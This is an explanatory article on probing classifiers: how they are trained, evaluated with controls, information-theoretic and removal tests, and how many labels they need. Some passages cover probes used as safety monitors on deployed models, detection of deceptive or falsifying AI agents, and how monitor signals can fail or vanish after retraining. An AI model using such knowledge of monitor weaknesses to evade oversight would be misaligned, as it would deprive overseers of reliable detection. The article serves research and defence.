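# The limits of supervised probing classifiers for finding out what neural networks know

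## What a probing classifier is and how it is used

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. A researcher might feed sentences to a language model, record the numbers at one point inside it, and train a probe to tell from those numbers alone whether each sentence is in the past tense. If the probe also does well on sentences it was not trained on, the numbers carry some information about tense. Researchers began using probes around 2015 to study networks whose inner workings were opaque even to their builders. By 2026, AI companies were also running probes on live traffic to detect misuse, since probes need little computing power.

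### Layers, activations and frozen weights

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and transforms it through a series of stages called layers. The last layer produces the output, such as a class for an image or the next word of a text. Each layer does arithmetic on the list it receives, using stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the list of numbers each layer produces, called its activation, depends on the input.

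A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an activation for each token at each layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In such a model, a message of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations, each made up of thousands of numbers.

The researcher freezes the network's weights before training the probe. Otherwise the network could learn the property during that training, and a good score would not show that the activations already encoded it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without affecting it.

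### The procedure

The first step is to choose a property, such as verb tense. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a careful test for tense in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. Their probe had to classify a sentence by whether its main-clause verb is in the present or the past.

The researcher next needs texts and labels, where a label is the answer attached to an example. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label their tense. They divided the sentences into a training set of 100,000, a validation set of 10,000 and a test set of 10,000, each with equal numbers of present and past. Researchers fit the probe's own weights on the training set and use the validation set for choices that fitting does not settle, such as which layer to use or when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched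 until the end, because a probe can memorise its training examples, and if a researcher tries twenty variants and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set, that score is partly luck. Conneau and colleagues also made sure that no main verb form occurred in more than one set, so memorising that "walked" is past would not help a probe at test time.

The researcher then runs every text through the frozen network and records the activations. The networks that Conneau and colleagues studied compress a sentence into a single list of numbers, which the probe can use directly. With a present-day language model, the researcher has to choose a layer and a way of combining the activations of many tokens. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe flags conversations where an error could do serious harm, chose layer 31 by cross-validation, holding out a different slice of the data in turn and comparing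 the results. They also tried six ways of combining tokens. Using only the last token consistently worked badly, and the methods that averaged over the whole conversation worked best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

The researcher then fits the probe to the training activations and their labels, and measures its accuracy on the test set. The score is hard to interpret without reference points. On the tense task, a coin flip gets 50%. A classifier that uses the words of the sentence, with no neural network, gets 77.7%, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense. Conneau and colleagues put a reasonable upper bound at 85%, the share of sentences for which a linguist among them judged the parser's label correct. A probe that scores 80% therefore beats the word-based classifier by only 2.3 points.

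Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, spelled out what such an experiment tests. The claim is that the activations contain features that predict the property, and that a particular family of probes, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use those features to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline does. This claim is much narrower than "the network has learned tense" and easier to check.

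### The linear probe, worked by hand

The simplest probe, and still the most common, is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. For an activation h with d numbers, the score is

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A function called the sigmoid turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

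For example, if an activation has just two numbers, (2, −1), and a probe has weights (0.8, 0.5) and bias −0.3, the score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 = 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the probe assigns a 69% chance that the property is present. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it classifies the property as present whenever the score is above zero. The boundary between the two classes is therefore a straight line through the plane of possible activations, or a flat surface when activations have thousands of numbers.

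Fitting means finding weights that make the probabilities agree with the labels. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for an example that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that lacks it. In the example above, it is 0.37 if the true label is yes and 1.17 if it is no. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. A fitting algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the penalty. If the label is yes, one step of size 0.1 moves the weights to about (0.862, 0.469) and the bias to −0.269, and the probability for this activation rises from 0.69 to 0.73. The algorithm repeats this over the whole training set many times. Alain and Bengio point out that a linear probe can't get stuck at a second-best solution, because the problem is convex, which means the penalty is shaped like a single bowl.

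Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe essentially this method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They record activations at one middle layer of the model, train the probe by minimising cross-entropy, apply the sigmoid, and act when the result exceeds a threshold. Their linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt.

### Probes with a hidden layer

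For some properties, no straight boundary separates the activations that have the property from those that lack it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and has the property exactly when they have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have it while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lack it. Whatever a linear probe's weights, its scores for the first two points add up to 2b, where b is the probe's bias, and its scores for the other two add up to the same total. The probe therefore cannot score both of the first two points above a threshold and both of the other two below it.

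A probe with a hidden layer can separate these points. It computes several intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then adds the results with weights. Two intermediate sums are enough here, h₁ + h₂ and −h₁ − h₂. After negatives are set to zero, they total 2 for both points that have the property and 0 for both that lack it. Practitioners call such a probe a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained linear probes and probes with one and three hidden layers of 256 units each on three language models of 4 to 8 billion weights. On a film-review dataset with 8,530 sentences for training and 1,066 each for validation and test, the probes predicted whether the review was positive or negative with accuracies of 74% to 87%.

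The extra flexibility makes a good score harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible probe may have learned to work out the property itself. Hewitt compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which does not show that the camera has learned to recognise them. Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed checking a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on labels assigned at random. But *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method by Belinkov (2021), cites the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information about a property the activations hold.

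Linear and flexible probes measure partly different things. A linear probe tests whether information is in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, while a flexible probe tests whether it can be recovered by more elaborate means. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to the raw code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing in front of the lion. Similarly, processing inside a network cannot add information about the input, but can only rearrange it or lose some of it.

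### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly. It is easy to understand and works well when the classes are balanced, but it misleads when they are not. If one message in a hundred is dangerous, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out, when some verdicts become correct and others become wrong. Khatri ran the same probes under different batch sizes and number formats and found that the share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy.

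Most recent papers on monitoring report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property above a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three positive examples scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative examples scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive example has the higher score in seven of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

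AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a probe used as an alarm needs one. On heavy traffic the threshold has to be strict, since a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Only the highest-scoring negatives cause false alarms at a strict threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all negatives, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. (The best language model they compared it with caught 55%.) The gap is wider in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents. One of its linear probes, for detecting falsification, reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of positive cases at a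 false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

### From sentence vectors to live traffic

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Alain and Bengio gave probes their name the next year, in work on image recognition. They fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into classes. The probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. The classes became easier to separate in the middle layers as a by-product of training, which did not explicitly require this.

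Meanwhile, researchers in language processing wanted to find out what their sentence embeddings contained. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes to predict which of eight length bands a sentence fell into. Always guessing the most common band gives 20.1% accuracy. Probes on the embeddings of a recurrent network, which processes words in order, reached 82% to 87%. Probes on a plain average of word vectors reached 45% to 65%, which was surprising because averaging would seem to discard sentence length. Adi and colleagues traced most of this to a statistical side effect of averaging, in which the average vector tends to get shorter as more word vectors go into it. The average therefore did contain information about sentence length, although no one had designed or trained it to.

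Conneau and colleagues extended the programme to ten properties in 2018. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place its most productive years between 2016 and 2019. Probes were then also used for monitoring. A deployed language model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation; McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less than language-model monitors of similar quality. The work of Kramár and colleagues contributed to probes that Google now runs in Gemini to detect misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) pairs a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier to catch attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that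 the texts used to train probes are now almost always synthetic, written by another language model.

Using probes to monitor networks, and not only to study them, makes it more important to know what their results show. A high test score shows that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from activations better than a suitable baseline. It does not show that the network uses that information, and the sentence-length result is a reason to check. Probes also need labels, which come from paid annotators or from an automatic labeller that makes mistakes, and a probe fitted to synthetic conversations may not work on real ones. A low score is also hard to interpret. Adi and colleagues assumed that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property, the embedding did not encode it, or at least not in a useful way, but that inference depends on the probe and the data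 as much as on the network. Belinkov points out a further limit that higher accuracy would not remove, which is that investigators have to choose the property in advance, so they cannot test for one that nobody thought to label.

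## Information a probe can decode and information the network uses

When a probe predicts verb tense well on held-out sentences, researchers may take the result to support any of three claims. The weakest is that some procedure can compute tense from the activations. A stronger claim is that the network represents tense, meaning that its processing has made tense easier to extract from the activations than from the raw text. The strongest is that the network uses tense, meaning that changing the tense information in the activations would change the output. A good test score establishes only the weakest claim. In 2019 and 2020 several groups devised tests that go further, and later work has corrected some of their results.

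### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising each word's part of speech, even if the network makes no distinction between nouns and verbs. The activation for a word usually reveals which word it is, so a probe with enough weights can learn from its training labels which part of speech goes with each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that has only two symbols for them and uses the same one for R and S. If the activations also identify each word, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and its score no longer shows that the network fails to distinguish them.

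Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word in a sentence, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they chose a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Because these tags were random, ELMo could not have learned them in training, and the probe had to learn them from the labels.

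A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may reflect the probe more than ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

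Selectivity can also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Word identity may simply be easier to decode from the first layer because it is closer to the input. Hewitt says this reopens the question of which layer better represents parts of speech but doesn't settle it.

Researchers have since adapted the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat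 this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

Judging a probe by its accuracy on a control task assumes that this accuracy depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper's method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had ranked it the most selective. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations let it tell the words apart, so control accuracy depends on the activations too. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a score as evidence about the network, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the property.

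### Why activations cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that finds a property and a probe that learns it. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

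H(T) is the entropy of the property, or its average uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimate H(T) at 3.61 bits for English parts of speech. Their best probe on BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, which implies that the activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. The true figure could be higher, because an imperfect probe misses some of the information in the activation. A more accurate probe gives a tighter estimate, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also object to penalising probes for memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

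This definition has an awkward consequence. Processing cannot add information, a fact known as the data-processing inequality, and BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Suppose also that no two sentences produce the same activation. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activation to the sentence, so the inequality would also hold in the other direction, and the two would contain the same amount of information about the property. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because activations are lists of real numbers, and two such lists are extremely unlikely to match exactly, though they ignore the limited precision with which computers store those numbers. The proof does not depend on BERT's training. It applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as its activations stay distinct, so a perfect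 probe would provide information only about the language and not about the network.

Real probes can underestimate the information in a network's activations, as the experiments comparing BERT with fastText show. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because one could recover the word from the activation and look up its vector. In six of eleven languages, however, the probes' estimate was lower for BERT. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. The probes could not extract the information in BERT's activations from the limited training data.

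So the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the property. Ease of extraction is also somewhat relevant to what the network can do, because its later layers perform a fixed amount of computation and cannot decode information stored in an arbitrarily complicated form. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not attempt a definition themselves. They noted that counting a probe's layers would be inadequate.

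### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such definition. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them already have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ for activation xᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the n labels cost

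L = −[log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)]

Suppose Alice uses a probe to encode a dataset's labels for Bob, who has the network's representations but not the labels. The length of the encoded labels, in bits, is the cross-entropy loss used to fit the probe. Bob doesn't have the trained probe either, so Alice must send that too. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels may shorten the encoded labels, but the probe itself takes many bits to send.

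The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The alternative, the online code, avoids sending weights. Alice first sends a small batch of labels uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that batch and use them to encode and decode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

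Suppose Alice has eight yes-or-no labels to send. She sends the first two uncompressed, which takes 2 bits. A probe trained on those two gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.75, so sending them takes 0.83 bits. A probe trained on the first four gives each of the remaining four correct labels a probability of 0.95, so sending them takes 0.30 bits. The whole message takes about 3.1 bits instead of 8. If the labels were random, the early ones would not help predict the later ones, and Alice would save nothing. The online code is therefore shorter when a probe can learn the property from few examples.

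Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, where word vectors do not yet depend on the sentence, accuracy was misleadingly higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. The variational code was also shorter for the real tags. Because it removes units that a probe doesn't need, it also showed how large a probe each task required. The last two stages of the probe shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random tags. Accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

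Description length can also separate a trained network from an untrained one. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random matrices. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on the first layer of this randomized network still reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained one. The description lengths, measured with online codes, differed more, at 294 kilobits for the randomized network and 192 for the trained one. This difference supports the claim that training made parts of speech more accessible, which the 97.8% accuracy alone does not. However, description length is computed only from activations and labels, so it cannot show whether the network uses the property.

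### Properties the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* whether a property is decodable even when it cannot help a network with its task. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this control dataset, tracking it could not help a network trained on those pairs. They trained one network on the control dataset and another of the same kind on an equally large sample in which tense varied, then probed both for tense using separate sentences.

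The results were almost identical. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the mixed sample. Guessing would score 50%. Controlling in a similar way for whether the subject or the object was singular also made little difference. The automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense matched earlier labels only 89% of the time, but the missorted sentences are unlikely to explain why the scores were so close.

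Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text, rather than from the sentence-comparison task. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full collection but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Some information remained even with random word vectors, as probes scored 63.1% after the past-tense training and 63.8% after the mixed training.

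An artificial task gave clearer evidence that a probe can decode information the network does not use. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers shrank the network's activations, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task itself stayed the same, so spare room in the activations may be part of the reason that irrelevant details survive. All these networks were small and of older designs, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general inference that a network uses whatever a probe can decode.

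### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by turning the probe against itself. A linear probe with weights w reads the activation h along a single direction. Its score will be the same for every input if one subtracts from h whatever part lies along that direction:

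h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Here w · h is the probe's weighted sum before the bias, and w · w is the sum of the squared weights. With the earlier weights (0.8, 0.5) and activation (2, −1), w · h is 1.1 and w · w is 0.89, so h′ is about (1.01, −1.62). The weighted sum for h′ is 0.8 × 1.01 − 0.5 × 1.62, which is zero apart from rounding. This operation is a projection onto the nullspace of w.

One projection is rarely enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often decode it from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one point. When a property has many possible labels, each round removes one direction per label.

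Deleting so many directions could damage the network whatever the property is, so they removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also supplied the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the last step. If performance recovered, that would suggest the removal had not destroyed much else.

One study removed information about individual properties from BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, since the word itself was visible in the input in this version of the test. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information changed word prediction only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties,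 probe accuracy showed no correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction, though six is a small sample.

The large drops were partly an artefact of removing too much. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of the three, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the original method could not show that BERT used those properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. They also tried LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could find. With both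 methods, removing the targeted directions did more damage than removing random ones for all three properties.

| Information removed | Word prediction in Elazar and colleagues | Same number of random directions | Word prediction with mean projection in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
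| Coarse parts of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The newer figures are better evidence that BERT uses these properties, because removing random directions now has almost no effect. They also make the dependence look much smaller. For grammatical relations, the loss fell from 87 points to about 15. The results can still be misleading if the removed directions also carry something correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence.

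### Why an unchanged output does not prove disuse

The removal test can fail in several ways to detect that a network uses a property, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries. First, the projection removes only what a linear probe can find. If the activations encode a property by whether two numbers have the same sign, no linear probe can detect it, so the procedure would stop at once and leave the information for a later layer to use.

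Later layers can also rebuild what the projection removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, fresh probes trained on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The probes' accuracy sometimes rose from one layer to the next.

The layer at which researchers delete a property also matters, because the network may have already finished using it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for their result on phrase boundaries, and another version of their experiment gives some support to this caution. When they hid the word and BERT had to guess it from context, deleting information about phrase ends from the final layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. Deleting the property therefore had a small effect, although the property had seemed irrelevant when the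 word was visible.

Average accuracy can also hide a network's dependence on information. In the hidden-word test, deleting information about coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. If conjunctions had been rare enough, overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

Ravichander and colleagues are more confident about negative results. They argue that if a model keeps its accuracy while researchers suppress a property, the model did not need that property for the task. That is reasonable if the suppression is complete, but it doesn't show that the model never uses the property, because the model may normally rely on it and use something else when it is missing.

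Researchers can also alter the information instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes what a model's activations encode about relative clauses and measures the effect on subject-verb agreement. Alteration can be more convincing than removal because researchers can predict how the model's answers should change. General damage would make the model worse, but would be unlikely to shift its answers in the predicted direction.

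### Detecting errors without correcting them

If a network uses the information that a probe finds, changing that information might be a way to control the network. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model states as fact. They gave seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion weights, 500 trivia questions each and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. They then tried to correct the wrong answers by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They tested six strengths, three along that direction and three against it. The probes detected errors with best AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, but steering corrected no wrong answers in any model.

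Roy and colleagues call this a robust asymmetry between detection and correction, but their design supports a narrower conclusion. They steered at one layer and one position, just before the first token of the answer, and repeated the test at one other layer. They steered along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, which need not match the weights of the fitted probe. They acknowledge that this direction may merely accompany errors or that the intervention may have been too crude, and that they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data. The probes were also weak, so the direction may have been a poor estimate of whatever signal exists.

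Using correction as the test can also miss a signal that the model uses. If a model never learned who wrote a certain novel, steering can't supply the author's name, but the model's activations might still contain a signal of ignorance that it uses, for example, to decide whether to hedge. A better test would have counted every change in the answers, including those from right to wrong or from one wrong answer to another. The paper reports only corrections, so a reader can't tell whether the steering had any effect.

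Two details in the paper also call for caution. The correction rate stayed at 0% even when the models chose their words partly at random, although a second random draw would probably fix an occasional error without any steering. For one model, the probe's AUROC is 0.157 below a simpler detector's in the paper's text but 0.101 below it in the table. The failure to correct errors matters to anyone who hopes to control a model through a probe, but it is weak evidence that models do not use the information a probe decodes.

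### Decodability is enough for detection

Defenders of probes can reply that monitoring does not require knowing what information the network uses. If a pattern in the activations reliably accompanies dangerous requests, a probe can flag those requests whether or not the network uses the pattern. On this view, most of the criticism above applies to using probes to explain networks, and much less to using them to catch misuse. Memorisation also matters less, because an operator only needs the probe to give correct verdicts on new traffic, however it reaches them.

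Roy and colleagues make a version of this argument for their own probes. In the five largest models, a simpler detector based on the probability the model gave to its own words did better than the probe. But that detector works only after the model starts writing, whereas a probe can be run beforehand, in time for a system to look up documents or decline to answer. The probes' weak performance limits this argument, since before the first token those on the four largest models had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.66. Other monitoring probes do far better, including McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations. All of these probes can be worth running without evidence that the network uses the information they decode.

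A monitor does need the association it relies on to hold on the data it will meet, not only on its training examples, where the label may correlate with some incidental feature of the text. Information that the network doesn't use carries an extra risk. BERT predicted visible words just as well after researchers deleted phrase boundaries from its final layer, and further training could presumably remove a signal that a monitor relies on without visibly changing the model's behaviour. A developer who updates a model would therefore have to test its probes again.

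## What labels cost and how many a probe needs

Fitting a linear probe takes little computing power, so most of the work in building one is producing the labels. Someone has to define the property, find texts that have it, annotate them and check the annotations, then repeat these steps for each new property. Retesting a probe after a model update also takes labelled examples.

### Where the effort goes

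In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) on seven open language models. Ambition has no grammatical definition, as verb tense does, so they had to write down which features make a text count as ambition. In their data, a sentence about aiming for a million followers this year counts, but one about needing the followers to see something does not, although both express a wish. Labels can only be as clear as that definition, and Abdelwahab and colleagues admit that some of their examples were quite subjective.

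Finding positive examples takes a lot of reading when the property is rare. If one text in 1,000 has it, an investigator who samples at random needs about 100,000 texts to get 100 positives. At 30 seconds per text, reading them all would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. An automatic filter can reduce the reading. If it caught every positive and wrongly flagged 1% of the other texts, a person would have to read only about 1,100 texts, made up of 100 positives and 999 false alarms. But a real filter also misses some positives, probably the unusual ones. Those would be missing from both the training set and the test set, so the probe's test score would not measure how well it handles them.

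Annotation can be cheap if a machine does it, as the automatic parser did for verb tense. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. People labelled only 360 to 600 texts per concept, to check how accurate the automatic labels were.

Such checks can turn up serious errors. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied how the directions that encode concepts change from layer to layer, using about 250 pairs of texts for each of 17 concepts. One text in each pair was supposed to express the concept and the other to lack it. Language models wrote the texts, and Henry kept a pair only if several models agreed on the label. When 31 people reviewed 180 of the pairs, only 119 (66%) passed. None of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, because the texts that were supposed to be morally neutral were morally bad. Similarly, in many of the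 deception pairs, the negative text expressed the opposite of deception instead of being unrelated to it. Separately, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out) had their labels reversed until Henry corrected them.

A good test score would not have exposed the faulty negatives. Henry points out that a probe separates opposites well. The probe would score highly on good and bad texts even though its training data contained no neutral ones.

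Supervised methods need labelled data for every concept, as Barez and colleagues note, so researchers must repeat the labelling for each new property. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of contrasting stories. Checking that many concepts with 360 hand labels each would take about 373,000 labels. Adding another model can take much less labelling, because labels that describe a text remain valid whichever model reads it. Abdelwahab and colleagues used the same datasets for all seven of their models. However, researchers have to collect new labels for each model when the labels describe what the model did, such as whether it lied.

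### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a probe classifies 85% of 200 test items correctly. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5 points. The probe's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many labels.

Comparing two probes takes many more. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 85% and the other 87%, and an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each probe has its own test set, the number of items per probe is

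n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.02² ≈ 4,700

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The 0.02 in the denominator is squared, so a difference of one point would need about four times as many items.

It is much cheaper to test both probes on the same items. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test for this, which considers only the items where exactly one probe is right. If the second probe alone is right on b items and the first alone on c, the statistic is

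χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the second probe alone is right on 4% of items and the first alone on 2%. About 1,200 shared items then give 80% power. The expected counts are 48 and 24, for a statistic of 8. The saving depends on how often the probes disagree. If they disagreed on 12% of items instead of 6%, with the same two-point difference in accuracy, the test would need about twice as many.

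For a rare property, the number of positive examples usually limits what a test can show. If a probe detects all ten positives in a held-out test set, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate still extends down to 69%.

### A rule for the size of the training set

Zhu and colleagues found that common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and that researchers had no quantitative method for choosing a size. They proposed first running a pilot study, which compares the two set-ups on a small dataset and measures the gap between their scores. The investigator then collects enough training data to bring each score within half that gap of the best score its kind of probe could reach. If both scores are that close, the comparison should come out the same way as it would with the best scores.

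To convert the gap into a number of examples, they use a textbook bound on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall short of the best in its family:

bound = √(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

Here |F| is the number of different probes the investigator could have fitted, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of training examples. For a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers, with δ set to one in 100 million, they calculate that a bound of 5 points requires 40,000 training examples. That bound would suit a pilot gap of 10 points. If the training set is eight times as large as each of the validation and test sets, the dataset totals 50,000 examples. A pilot gap of 2 points would require 25 times as many examples.

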